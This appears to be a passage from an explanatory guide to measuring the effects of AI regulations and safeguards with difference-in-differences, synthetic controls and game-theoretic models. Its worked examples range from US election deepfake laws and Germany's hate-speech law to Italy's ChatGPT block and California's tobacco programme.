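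In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) propose using difference-in-differences to study rules that require human oversight of AI, since some jurisdictions adopt them earlier than others. They haven't produced any estimates yet. Their equation uses the same "before" and "after" periods for every jurisdiction, so it would need to be adapted for laws with different start dates.

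### AI content in US election campaigns

Between 2019 and 2025, 26 US states passed laws on AI-generated content in elections. Most require a label on deceptive content, while Texas and Minnesota prohibit it. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) studied whether candidates in states with such laws used less AI. The researchers compiled a list of 12,977 candidates for federal, state and local office from 2023 to 2025, and gathered text and images from their websites, X accounts and emails. About 7,200 candidates had content that the researchers could score.

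A commercial detector flagged 7.6 percent of the text samples as at least partly AI-generated, and an OpenAI model flagged 6.1 percent of the images. Both tools make mistakes. In a check on 340 images labelled by earlier researchers, the OpenAI model matched 78 percent of the labels, and most of its errors were missed AI images. Gueorguieva and colleagues combined the results into a score for each candidate, from 0 for no AI content to 1 for only AI content.

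They then ran a two-way fixed-effects regression, counting a candidate as regulated if the state's law took effect before the election. The regression also adjusted for incumbency, party, campaign funding and other characteristics.

| Candidates | Estimated difference | 95% interval | Number of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 | 7,175 |
| Federal | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 | 817 |
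| State | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 | 6,205 |
| Municipal | +0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 | 144 |

The researchers conclude that there was no overall association, and that regulated candidates used modestly less AI content in federal races only. But these numbers are large compared with how little AI content candidates used. The researchers transformed the scores in a way that barely alters small values, so we can read the estimates roughly as points on the original scale. In 2024, the average score was 0.062 for US House candidates and 0.057 for candidates to state lower houses. The interval for all candidates therefore ranges from removing nearly all AI content to increasing it by about 40 percent, which is too wide for us to determine whether the laws worked.

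For federal candidates, the estimate of −0.035 is more than half the average score in size, which would be a remarkably large effect for laws that don't restrict most AI content. The estimate also rests on very few people. A regression that holds each state constant can estimate a law's effect only from states with elections both before and after it. Fourteen states meet this condition across all offices, but the dataset has only 18 federal candidates outside 2024, all from special elections to the House.

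Based on the dates of those elections and the laws, Utah appears to be the only state that held one federal election before its law and another after it. If so, the federal result depends on whether AI content rose less between 2023 and 2024 in Utah than in Virginia and Rhode Island, the other two states with special elections in 2023. Each state contributed at most two candidates that year. With so few candidates, the published interval can't be trusted. Gueorguieva and colleagues also report no check of the trends before the laws.

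The estimates for federal and state candidates differ by only 0.009, far less than the uncertainty in either. The results therefore don't show that the laws affected federal candidates but not state ones, even though only the federal interval excludes zero.

A second regression, on 6,285 candidates, gave estimates in the opposite direction. Candidates under a labelling law scored 0.003 higher than those without any law, and candidates under a prohibition scored 0.009 higher. This regression controls less strictly for differences between states, so lasting differences can affect its estimates. The prohibition estimate can't reflect a change over time, because neither Texas nor Minnesota changed its status during the study. Campaigns there may have used more AI for other reasons.

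The biggest problem is the choice of outcome. Most of the laws cover "materially deceptive" content, such as a fake recording of an opponent, whereas the score covers everything from a candidate's biography to a cartoon. If 1 percent of AI content were deceptive and a law eliminated all of it, the average score would fall from 0.060 to 0.0594, a difference that no study of this size could detect. The researchers also didn't analyse video, where some of the most harmful fakes would appear, or content from anyone but the candidates' campaigns.

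The amount of AI content is also the wrong measure of compliance with a labelling law, because a campaign can comply by labelling its images and still publish as many as before. Gueorguieva and colleagues checked 505 X posts with images that the model had flagged and found no labels. This doesn't prove that anyone broke the law, since many of the images may not have been deceptive.

The researchers state that their results are not evidence that the laws changed candidates' behaviour. A better test would have people judge which content is deceptive and count how much of it carries a label. Many of these laws apply only in the last 90 days or so before an election, and X posts are dated, so a researcher could also check whether deceptive posts drop when that period begins, and whether they drop at the same time in states without a law.

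### A staggered release on Change.org

Companies often release a feature in some countries before others, which can allow a cleaner comparison than a law does. In 2023 the petition website Change.org introduced a tool that uses AI to draft a petition from a short description. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access in October, and Australians got it about eleven weeks later. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) used the delay to estimate the tool's effects. Although the tool isn't a safeguard, a company could evaluate one in the same way.

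The design avoids several problems of the campaign study. Two employees told the researchers that Australia had to wait because of internal logistics, so the delay was unrelated to how its petitions were doing. The launch dates are known, and users in all four countries got the same tool. The researchers had 65 weeks of data from before the company began testing the tool. They left out the 26 weeks of testing, when an unknown share of users had access.

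The tool lengthened the median petition by 54 words (95 percent interval 47 to 60), from 110 words before, and made petitions more alike. People who rated a sample of 417 petitions found those written with access to the tool better written and more persuasive. But the share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points (interval −6.4 to 1.3), so there is no sign that the tool helped petitions win support.

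Corpus and colleagues ran several checks. Before the tool launched, trends in the two groups of countries had similar slopes. In a placebo test, which runs the same analysis where no effect should exist, they pretended the tool had launched a year earlier and found no significant effect. They also built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of Australia, New Zealand and India, and found effects in the same direction and of similar size.

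The most convincing evidence came when Australia also got the tool. Before the launch, fewer than 1 percent of petition titles contained "implement", a word the AI used often. The share rose to between 4 and 5 percent, first in the three countries with early access and then in Australia around December. A confounder could explain this pattern only if it affected each group at about the time that group got the tool.

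The researchers did not use difference-in-differences to estimate the tool's effect on participation, because the number of people writing petitions had followed different trends in the two groups before the launch. They used a forecasting model instead.

Australia was still an imperfect comparison, because Australians could paste in text from ChatGPT. In the last week before Australians got the built-in tool, a classifier flagged 28 percent of their petitions as AI-written, compared with 68 percent in the other countries. Some were false alarms, since the classifier had flagged about 9 percent in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The study therefore estimates the effect of adding a built-in tool when other AI is already available. The effect of AI writing as a whole is probably larger.

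Relying on one comparison country is also risky. Australia held a national referendum on 14 October 2023, two weeks into the eleven-week period, which could have changed what Australians petitioned about and how many people signed. It can hardly explain a 49 percent increase in petition length elsewhere, but it could have shifted the share of petitions that reached ten signatures by a few percentage points. That share fell by 5.3 points relative to Australia. The fall is statistically significant if the researchers allow for shocks that hit all countries in the same month (p = 0.001), but not if they allow for shocks particular to each country (p = 0.074). With only four countries, neither p-value is very reliable.

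### Germany's hate-speech law and attacks on refugees

Few studies have measured the effect of a rule on digital technology on physical harm. One of the best is *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024), which examines whether Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) reduced attacks on refugees. The act threatens large social media platforms with fines of up to €50 million if they fail to remove hateful posts promptly. It became law in October 2017, and the penalties applied from January 2018.

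The law applied throughout Germany, so there were no untreated towns, and the researchers instead compared towns by how much the law was likely to matter there. The far-right party AfD had the largest Facebook following of any German party, and its page had become a hub for anti-refugee posts. If removing hateful posts prevents attacks, attacks should have fallen most in towns where many people followed that page. The researchers found that attacks fell by 1 percent for each additional standard deviation of AfD followers per resident.

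This is still difference-in-differences, with degrees of exposure in place of two groups. It assumes that, without the law, attacks would have followed the same trend in towns with many AfD followers and towns with few. There is good reason to doubt this, because Germany passed the law in response to a surge in online hate after more than a million refugees arrived in 2015 and 2016. Attacks on refugees peaked in early 2016 and were well below that peak by the time the law passed. If they had risen most in towns with many AfD followers, they could also have fallen most there even without the law.

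Jiménez Durán and colleagues report that the trends were similar before the law, and that neither the end of the refugee crisis nor local support for the AfD explains the result. They also classified 10,080 incidents by the number of attackers and found that the effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person. This suggests that the law made it harder to organise attacks online. Surveys showed no improvement in social media users' attitudes to refugees. Any other explanation of the result would also have to account for the larger fall in group attacks.

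The online results fit this explanation but are harder to interpret. After the law took effect, tweets about refugees became 19 percent less toxic among the quarter of users who had been the most toxic before. The researchers could collect only tweets that Twitter hadn't deleted, so part of this fall is due to the removal of the worst posts. The attack records come from a non-profit organisation, so Twitter's deletions don't affect them.

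Without a comparison group, we could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the law. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *New research analyses impact of far-right campaigns in Germany* (2018) found that openly racist posts decreased after the law, while posts in coordinated far-right campaigns rose from about 90,000 to 300,000 a month. Far-right groups may have adapted to the law by avoiding openly racist language, or they may have been growing anyway. We can't determine which explanation is right from counts before and after the law alone.

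### When a rule changes what happens elsewhere

All these comparisons assume that an intervention in one place doesn't affect the comparison places. Such an effect is called a spillover, and it is especially likely with AI products because the same model usually serves everyone.

A company may find it cheaper to follow the strictest rule everywhere than to maintain different versions for different states. Suppose that the chatbot law in the first example prevents 5 incidents per million in the regulated states and, because companies extend most of their changes to everyone, 4 per million elsewhere. The other states then fall from 50 to 41 instead of 45:

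(30 − 40) − (41 − 50) = −1

The law now does more good, yet the estimate shrinks from −5 to −1. If companies made identical changes everywhere, the estimate would be zero, and an opponent of the law could cite the study as proof that the law had failed.

Displacement causes the opposite error. Suppose the law prevents nothing, but scammers move their activity from regulated to unregulated states. If the two groups of states have equal numbers of users, incidents might fall to 30 instead of 35 in the regulated states and stay at 50 instead of falling to 45 in the others. The estimate would be −10, although the total number of incidents is the same as it would have been without the law.

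A comparison can also mislead when the two places share a border or a language. Jiménez Durán and colleagues cite an earlier study that compared right-wing Twitter users in Germany with those in Austria, where the German law didn't apply. But Austrians and Germans read and answer many of the same posts. If the law made German users more polite, Austrian conversations may have improved as well, which would make the law look less effective than it was.

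To test whether companies vary their products by place, researchers can send the same requests to a chatbot from a regulated and an unregulated state and compare the answers. In Grok's case, comparing countries could measure the effect of blocking images only where they were illegal, but it would almost entirely miss the effect of the limits that X applied to everyone.

If a company makes the same changes everywhere, comparing companies may be better than comparing places. The German law covered only platforms with more than two million users. Jiménez Durán and colleagues compared the use of covered platforms with the use of others in Germany, then subtracted the same difference in other countries. This method, called a triple difference, removes the effect of anything that made large platforms grow faster everywhere. The researchers estimate that the law increased the number of people using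 the covered platforms by 8.1 percent, perhaps because some users prefer a site with less abuse. The estimate could still be wrong if people moved from one group of platforms to the other.

### Local and national effects

A regional comparison can measure only the difference an intervention makes between places. It subtracts any effect that all places share:

change in regulated states = trend + shared effect + local effect

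change in other states = trend + shared effect

difference = local effect

Macroeconomists face this problem when they study government spending. In *Fiscal Stimulus in a Monetary Union* (2014), Nakamura and Steinsson compared US states during military build-ups, which bring far more contracts to some states than to others. They found that when military spending in a state rises by 1 percent of its output relative to other states, its output rises by about 1.5 percent relative to theirs.

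A nationwide increase in spending would not necessarily raise national output by 1.5 times as much. The Federal Reserve might respond to a national boom by raising interest rates, and the government would eventually have to raise federal taxes. Both affect every state, so a comparison between states doesn't capture their effects. The national effect could be smaller or larger than the regional one, depending on how the Fed reacts.

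Regional estimates can also include indirect effects. An abstract by Guren, McKay, Nakamura and Steinsson, in the American Economic Association's *Identification in Macro-Finance* (2020), discusses the effect of house prices on spending. When house prices rise in a city, homeowners spend more, local shops hire staff, and the staff spend their wages nearby. Under certain conditions, dividing the city-level estimate by a local spending multiplier gives the direct effect. If spending rose by 6 cents for each extra dollar of housing wealth and the multiplier was 1.5, the direct effect would be 4 cents.

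An AI law could have good or bad effects that reach states with and without it. A law in a few large states might lead a company to train its next model more carefully, which would benefit users everywhere. Or the company's only safety team might spend the year on paperwork for those states and neglect a fault that affects all users. A comparison between states would miss both effects, so a researcher who scaled up the regional estimate to the national population could get the total badly wrong.

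Local and national figures can differ widely, as they do in the German study. The data contain about 2,000 attacks on refugees a year, so a 1 percent reduction would be about 20. Jiménez Durán and colleagues also compared Germany with a weighted average of countries drawn from a pool of 21 others, and estimated that the law prevented about 250 hate crimes a year. Much of the gap may exist because the second figure includes hate crimes against people other than refugees. But if the law also prevented attacks in towns with hardly any AfD followers, only the comparison between countries would include them.

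## Building a comparison from several places

The estimate that Germany's hate-speech law prevented about 250 hate crimes a year came from comparing Germany with a weighted average of other countries, called a synthetic control. Economists use synthetic controls when only one or very few places adopted a rule and no other single place is similar enough to serve as the comparison. Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced the method in 2003 to estimate how much terrorism had cost the Basque Country's economy, which they compared with a mix of two other Spanish regions.

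### Choosing the weights

The researcher first assembles a donor pool, the untreated places that may be included in the average. Suppose one state passes a chatbot law at the end of year 3, and states A and B never pass one. The table gives incidents per million users.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with the law | 12 | 14 | 16 | 13 |
| State A | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
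| State B | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| Two-thirds of A plus one-third of B | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |

Before the law, state A had fewer incidents than the treated state and state B had more, but the mix matches the treated state exactly in all three years. In year 4 the same mix has 18 incidents, which is the estimate of what would have happened in the treated state without the law. The treated state had 13, so the estimated effect is 13 − 18 = −5 incidents.

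An exact match is rare in real data, so the researcher looks for the closest one. Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, sets out the calculation. The researcher chooses the weights that minimise

Σₕ vₕ (Xₕ − Σⱼ wⱼXₕⱼ)²

subject to wⱼ ≥ 0 for every donor j, and Σⱼ wⱼ = 1.

- Xₕ is the treated place's value for predictor h. A predictor can be an earlier value of the outcome, or something else that helps to forecast it, such as average income.
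- Xₕⱼ is the same predictor in donor j.
- wⱼ is the weight on donor j.
- vₕ is the importance of matching predictor h. Researchers often pick the v's that make the mix track the outcome most closely before the intervention.

The estimated effect in a later period t is then Yₜ − Σⱼ wⱼYⱼₜ, the treated place's outcome minus that of the mix.

Requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to one prevents extrapolation. Suppose the treated state had 30 incidents per million and the two donors had 10 and 20. Weights of −1 and 2 would give exactly 30, but only by assuming that the pattern between the donors continues far beyond both. With the required weights, the weighted average can't exceed 20, so the researcher sees that the fit is poor and should probably give up on the method.

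In the first example, difference-in-differences would also have given −5, because incidents rose by 2 a year in all three states. The two methods give different estimates when trends aren't parallel. Suppose state A has 10 incidents every year, B has 10, 14, 18 and 22, and the treated state has 10, 11 and 12 before the law and 11 after it. Three-quarters of A plus one-quarter of B matches the treated state in the first three years and gives 13 in year 4, so the estimate is −2. Difference-in-differences would give −4 if it used the simple average of A and B as the comparison and the mean of the first three years as the baseline.

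### California's tobacco programme

In November 1988 Californians approved Proposition 99, which raised the state's cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack from January 1989 and paid for anti-smoking education and advertising. In *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller estimated the proposition's effect on the number of packs sold per person per year, using sales figures from tax records for 1970 to 2000.

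Their donor pool contained 38 states. They left out the District of Columbia and 11 states that introduced large tobacco programmes or raised cigarette taxes by at least 50 cents during the period. The predictors were cigarette prices, income, the share of people aged 15 to 24, beer consumption, and cigarette sales in 1975, 1980 and 1988. The best match was 33 percent Utah, 23 percent Nevada, 20 percent Montana, 16 percent Colorado and 7 percent Connecticut, with nothing from the other 33 states.

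Cigarette sales in this mix were 91.6 packs per person in 1988, close to California's 90.1, while the average for the 38 states was 114.2. After 1988 sales fell much faster in California than in the mix. Abadie and colleagues estimate that the programme reduced sales by almost 20 packs per person a year on average, or about 25 percent, and by 26 packs in 2000.

An earlier analysis compared California with the rest of the country and estimated a reduction of about 14 packs in 1997. Abadie and colleagues estimate 24 for the same year. They attribute part of the difference to states such as Massachusetts and Florida, which had copied California's approach by then. Including these states in the comparison makes the policy's effect look smaller than it was, because similar policies were also reducing smoking there.

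The study measures cigarette sales rather than illness, and Californians could have bought cigarettes in other states or from smugglers. Abadie and colleagues argue that cheaper states were too far away for most Californians, and that smuggling would have had to be massive to explain the gap. A fall in smoking is strong evidence of a later fall in disease, because doctors have studied that link for decades. Few measures of AI use have such a well-understood connection to harm.

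### Placebo tests and the 1/39 limit

To see whether chance could explain the gap, Abadie and colleagues pretended that each of the 38 donor states had adopted the programme in 1988 instead of California. They built a synthetic control for each state, with California now among the donors, and measured how far the state diverged from it after 1988. If many states had diverged as much as California did, the original result would have been weak evidence that the programme had an effect.

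Some states can't be matched well even before 1988. New Hampshire had the highest cigarette sales in the pool every year, so no average of other states could reach its level. Before 1988, its synthetic control was typically wrong by about 59 packs, compared with less than 2 for California's. A large gap after 1988 would therefore not be evidence that anything had changed in New Hampshire. To allow for this, Abadie and colleagues divided each state's average squared error after 1988 by its average squared error before. California's ratio was about 130, and no other state's was as high.

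The p-value is California's rank as a fraction of all the states compared:

p = number of states with a ratio at least as large as California's / total number of states

California always counts as one of those states, so the numerator is at least 1. With 38 donors and California, the smallest possible p-value is 1/39, or 0.026, which is what Abadie and colleagues got. Even if the programme had ended smoking in California overnight, the p-value would have been the same. If one donor state's ratio had been larger than California's, the p-value would have been 2/39, or 0.051, just above the usual 5 percent threshold.

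With 18 donors or fewer, no result can pass the 0.05 threshold, because the smallest possible p-value with 18 donors is 1/19, or about 0.053. *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (Lei and Sudijono, 2024) proposes leaving out two places at a time instead of one, which produces many more comparisons and a finer scale of p-values. The refinement makes little difference for California, where it gives a p-value of 0.024, but it would matter more for a law with a dozen possible donors.

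These p-values are also valid only if every state was equally likely to adopt the programme. California was not a random choice, since it led a national wave of anti-smoking laws. Lei and Sudijono calculate that their p-value could rise above 0.05 if some states were more than about 1.4 times as likely as the average state to adopt. They consider the result robust to moderate confounding. That margin is small for AI laws, because a state with many AI companies or a recent scandal may be several times as likely as others to pass one.

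### A long and close fit

A synthetic control is credible if it tracked the treated place closely for a long time, because the two then probably respond to the same underlying causes. A close fit over a short period may be luck. If some mix of donors can match three yearly figures exactly, a mix of at most four donors can do so, even if those four have nothing in common with the treated place. Abadie and colleagues had 19 years of data from before Proposition 99, while a researcher studying a chatbot law that took effect in January 2026 would have three full years of data between ChatGPT's release and the law.

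Monthly data would give 36 points instead of three, but the incident records are too sparse for the extra points to help much. Abraham and colleagues found 0.6 driverless-car incidents a month, so dividing them among states or countries would leave mostly zeros. If the treated state and ten donors all recorded no incidents for three years, every mix of those donors would fit perfectly, and the researcher could not choose between them.

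*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats public databases as a lower bound on harm and notes that a single authoritative source rarely exists. A lower bound can establish that some harm occurred, but a synthetic control also requires the share of incidents that go unrecorded to change in the same way in the treated place and in the mix of comparison places. This condition fails if, for example, a local newspaper in the treated place hires a technology reporter and a larger share of incidents there is recorded as a result.

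Researchers could use official statistics with a longer history, such as fraud complaints or hospital admissions, but AI may be involved in only a small part of the total. If AI plays a role in 5 percent of frauds and a law prevents a fifth of those, total fraud falls by 1 percent. Before 1988, California's synthetic control typically differed from the state's actual cigarette sales by about 1.5 percent, so even with a fit that good, researchers couldn't distinguish the law's effect from error.

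### Donors that are really untreated

Abadie and colleagues ended their study in 2000 because so many other states were adopting tobacco measures by then. AI laws are spreading faster. Twenty-six states have laws on AI-generated content in elections, which leaves 24 possible donors. The lowest possible p-value for a study of one adopting state is therefore 1/25, or 0.04. If six more states passed such laws, no result could be significant at the 5 percent level.

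Spillovers can also reach the donors. In *Control VAR*, Pala (2025) uses Germany as a comparison for the United States to study natural disasters, and acknowledges that Hurricane Katrina somewhat affected economic uncertainty even in Germany. AI products connect places much more directly. When a company makes the same changes everywhere, a synthetic control is as vulnerable as difference-in-differences.

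When a developer builds a safeguard into a model and releases it worldwide on one day, no places without the safeguard remain for comparison. The researcher would have to build the comparison from other companies' products. That could work for a harm that many similar products cause, provided their developers didn't copy the safeguard and users didn't switch products.

### No other shocks, and no early response

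This method works only if nothing else affects the treated place differently from its synthetic control after the intervention starts. In 1994 California also banned smoking in enclosed workplaces, so the estimate for later years includes the ban's effect as well as those of the original tax and advertising. Abadie and colleagues describe the estimate as the effect of a large-scale programme, which is reasonable because Proposition 99 had set off a wave of local smoking bans. Effects are often harder to separate in AI cases. Comparing Grok with a mix of other platforms could not have separated the effects of its paywall, its refusals and the official investigations.

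A new model released everywhere on the same day can still bias the comparison if people in the treated place use it more than people in the donor places. Suppose a new image generator would add 8 incidents per million people in the treated state without a law, and adds 4 in its synthetic control. If the law prevents 4 of the 8, incidents rise by 4 in both, and the law appears to have done nothing. Matching on earlier incidents can't reveal this difference in demand if nothing like the new generator existed before.

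The method also assumes that nobody reacts before the start date. In the earlier deepfake app example, monthly cases fell from 100 to 75 before the ban began. A researcher who matches cases right up to the start date will favour donors where cases were also falling, perhaps for unrelated reasons. If cases in those donors keep falling and reach 70, the same as under the ban, the estimated effect is zero. Abadie and colleagues suggest moving the start date back to the first period in which the outcome could have reacted. For the EU's ban on nudification apps, that means no later than 27 July 2026, when the ban became law, and probably earlier. An earlier start date leaves fewer months for matching, and AI researchers already have few.

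### The freedom to choose predictors

The weights come from a formula, but the researcher decides which predictors go into it. One researcher might match incidents in every earlier year, another only the average, and a third the first, middle and last years. Each choice can produce a different mix of donors and a different estimate.

Ferman, Pinto and Possebom (2018), in *Cherry Picking with Synthetic Controls*, measured how much this matters by simulating interventions that had no effect. They tried seven common ways of choosing predictors and counted how often at least one gave a result significant at the 5 percent level. With 12 periods before the intervention, a realistic number for an AI product with a year of monthly data, this happened up to 14 percent of the time. Seven independent tests would have produced a false positive about 30 percent of the time; the rate was lower here because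 the seven versions overlap. Even so, a researcher who picked the most significant result could be wrong nearly three times as often as the p-value implied.

Even with 400 earlier periods, the rate was around 13 percent, mainly because of two of the seven choices: matching only the average and matching only three values. Ferman and colleagues recommend dropping both, which greatly reduces the risk in long records but reduces it less in short ones.

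The original California study matched cigarette sales in only three of the 19 years before the programme, which is one of the choices Ferman and colleagues advise against. Ferman and colleagues reran the study in 14 ways, using the seven choices with and without the other predictors. The versions that fitted well gave reductions of similar size, but p-values ranged from 0.026 to 0.077, because California had the largest ratio in some versions and the third largest in others. These results still support the conclusion that the programme reduced smoking, but the evidence is somewhat weaker than the original p-value suggests.

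Ferman and colleagues found a less reassuring case in research on oil discoveries. All 14 versions of a synthetic control for Ecuador fitted its earlier income well, but only two showed a significant effect of oil on income. Someone who published just one of those two would have misled readers without making a visible mistake. They suggest reporting several versions and averaging their test statistics into a single placebo test, which for Ecuador gave a p-value of 0.308.

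### Synthetic difference-in-differences

*Synthetic Difference in Differences* (Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues, 2018) combines the two methods. It weights the donors so that their average runs parallel to the treated place before the intervention, though not necessarily at the same level. Suppose a state had 30, 32 and 34 incidents per million in the three years before its law, and the donors are states A and B from the first example. No average of the two comes close to 30, so an ordinary synthetic control fails. But all three states rise by 2 a year, so the new method predicts 36 for year 4. If the state has 31, the estimated effect is −5.

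The researcher also gives weights to the earlier periods. Periods that help to predict the donors' later outcomes count for more, so a decade in which people smoked for different reasons may count for nothing. The final step is the two-way fixed-effects regression from the previous section with both sets of weights added. It finds the β that minimises

Σᵢ Σₜ ωᵢνₜ (Yᵢₜ − αᵢ − λₜ − βDᵢₜ)²

where ωᵢ is the weight on place i and νₜ is the weight on period t. Setting all the weights equal gives ordinary difference-in-differences.

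This removes much of the freedom that worried Ferman and colleagues, because the standard version matches all the earlier outcomes by a fixed rule. It also spreads the weight over more donors, so one unusual donor matters less. Arkhangelsky and colleagues compared the three methods on the California data.

| Method | Change in packs per person per year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | −27.4 | 16.4 |
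| Synthetic control | −19.8 | 7.7 |
| Synthetic difference-in-differences | −13.4 | 7.6 |

All three methods indicate that the programme reduced smoking, but the largest estimate is twice the smallest. Arkhangelsky and colleagues argue that the method that gave the smallest estimate is often the most credible when the methods disagree. The 95 percent interval for that estimate runs from roughly −28 to +2 and just includes zero. The programme was large and had 31 years of good data, so evaluators of AI laws should expect to be less certain.

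The combined method helps with places whose level of harm is unusually high or low, which could include the states and countries where people use AI most. It does not correct for spillovers, simultaneous shocks or missing records.

### Italy's ChatGPT block

In March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority objected that OpenAI was unlawfully collecting and processing personal data. According to *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024), ChatGPT was then unavailable in Italy from 31 March to 28 April. This is an unusually good case for a synthetic control because the authority gave no public warning, it acted for privacy reasons, and people elsewhere in the EU could still use ChatGPT.

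Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used other EU countries to estimate how many Italians tried to get around the block. They counted Google searches about VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, and users of Tor, which conceals where someone is connecting from. Their version of the method first estimates trends that the other countries share, then how closely Italy followed each one. They had data for 15 working days before the block and five after it.

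On the first working day of the block, searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than predicted, and they averaged 21 points higher over the week. Google scales each country's searches to its own busiest day, so 52 points is about half the volume of these searches on Italy's busiest day. The number of people using Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by about 10 percent (p = 0.039), while the number using the ordinary ones barely changed.

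Kreitmeir and Raschky also used difference-in-differences to compare programmers in Italy with those in Austria and France. In the first two working days, Italians who listed an employer or other organisation on their GitHub profiles were about half as likely as expected to release a new version of their software. The effect then disappeared. This was the only significant result among eight estimates for those two days, so it may be partly due to chance.

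Financial researchers who studied the same block found that gaps between buying and selling prices widened for Italian shares, apparently because small investors had lost a tool for understanding companies (WashU Olin, *A cautionary tale*, 2023).

These outcomes measure how much people evaded the block and how much it hurt programmers and investors, not harm from ChatGPT. To learn whether the block protected people's privacy, a researcher would need to know how much personal data OpenAI collected from Italians during those four weeks and how much it would have collected without the block. Counting recorded incidents would have helped little, because even if ChatGPT normally caused two a month in Italy, a month with none would occur by chance about one time in seven.

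### A comparison closer to harm

The study of deepfake forums by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, described earlier, comes closer because it counts activity in places where people share fake pornography. For one forum's deepfake section, they used the site's other 32 sections as the donor pool. They ran the same placebo test as in the California study. With 33 sections in total, the smallest possible p-value was 1/33, or about 0.03.

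Using sections of one site as donors helps because a day offline or a rise in the site's popularity affects all of them, so the comparison removes much of the disturbance. But the sections also share users. If regular members posted deepfakes instead of posting elsewhere on the site, posting in the donor sections would fall and the estimated increase would be too large. The estimate would be too small if newcomers who arrived for deepfakes also posted in other sections.

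The number of posts is also an uncertain guide to how many people were harmed. One post may contain fifty fake images of a woman, made without her consent, and another may only thank the person who posted them.

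## Responses that offset or replace an intervention

People react to interventions, and their reactions can cancel part of the benefit or add to it. The direct effect of an intervention is the change in harm if everyone went on behaving as before. The net effect is the change after users, companies and governments have responded:

net effect = direct effect + effect of responses

Suppose-style figures show how responses can offset a safeguard that sends dosage questions to a pharmacist's helpline. If the safeguard cut poisonings per question by a third and people asked as many questions as before, poisonings would fall from 300 to 200 a quarter. But if users came to trust the chatbot more and asked 20 percent more dosage questions, there would be 240 poisonings. If the company then laid off the staff who used to check its medical answers, the count might rise to 270. The direct effect would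 be −100 poisonings a quarter, and the net effect only −30. The net effect could shrink further if a health ministry saw the improvement and cancelled a warning campaign.

A randomised trial inside the chatbot would include the extra questions if it ran long enough for users to start trusting the safeguard. It would miss the effect of the layoffs, because they affect both groups of users, just as a comparison between regions misses effects common to all of them. It would also miss any users who moved to other tools, unless the researchers followed them there.

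### Seat belts and careless driving

The best-known claim that responses can cancel the entire benefit of a safety rule comes from the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that US rules requiring seat belts and other safety devices in new cars had not reduced road deaths. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been about 20 percent higher without the devices. Peltzman fitted a statistical model to the years before the rules, projected it forward, and found that the number of deaths after the rules took effect was about what the model predicted.

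Peltzman argued that many buyers would have wanted the safety devices anyway, so the rules changed less than they seemed to. He also argued that drivers who expect to survive a crash may drive faster or less carefully, which economists call risk compensation. In the yearly national data, fewer people in cars died than his model predicted, but more pedestrians did. He didn't find this pattern when he compared states.

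Later researchers had better data because US states began requiring seat belt use at different times, starting in 1984. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav used these laws in a 2003 study covering 1983 to 1997. They found that wearing seat belts reduced total road deaths, though by much less than the federal road-safety agency had assumed. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly. More careless driving should have increased deaths among pedestrians and others outside the car, whom seat belts don't protect.

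Cohen and Einav's results count against the idea that careless driving cancels most of the benefit of seat belts. The benefit could have been smaller than expected for another reason, for example if the people who obeyed the new laws were mostly careful drivers who seldom crashed. The results don't directly refute Peltzman, who studied rules about what carmakers install rather than laws requiring people to wear seat belts. The exact size of the effect is also uncertain, because Cohen and Einav worked before economists understood how staggered adoption of laws can distort estimates.

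An AI company could copy the pedestrian test by measuring a harm that its safeguard doesn't cover. If users with the helpline safeguard stop checking the chatbot's medical advice in general, its mistakes about which medicines are dangerous to combine should harm them more often. A trial that counted only wrong doses would miss this harm.

### When a developer leaves safety to its customers

Companies can also respond to rules that apply to others. Many AI products involve a developer, which makes a general-purpose model, and a deployer, which adapts it for a market such as hospitals. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to show that a weak rule on deployers alone can make the finished product less safe. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the work in July 2026.

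In their model, events happen in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer's model, the finished product, or both.
2. The developer decides how much to invest in safety and performance.
3. The deployer sees what the developer has done and adds its own investment.
4. The product goes on sale, and the two companies share the revenue.

In the simplest example, each extra unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, which the companies split equally. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the developer adds x and the deployer adds y, the developer's profit from safety is

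0.5(x + y) − x²

and the deployer's is the same with y² in place of x². Without regulation each company adds 0.25, because beyond that point another unit of safety costs it more than the half-unit of revenue it would receive. The table shows what happens under three possible rules. The profits leave out what the companies earn from performance, which is the same in every row.

| Minimum safety | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Total safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
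|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the product | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 for the product | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| 0.5 for the model, 1.0 for the product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A minimum safety level of 0.4 lowers the product's safety from 0.5 to 0.4, because the developer now knows that the deployer must reach 0.4 whatever happens. The developer can therefore spend nothing on safety, still collect half the revenue from the less safe product, and earn slightly more than before. An evaluator who looked only at deployers would see their safety work rise by 0.15 and might call the rule a success, even though the developer's work falls by 0.25.

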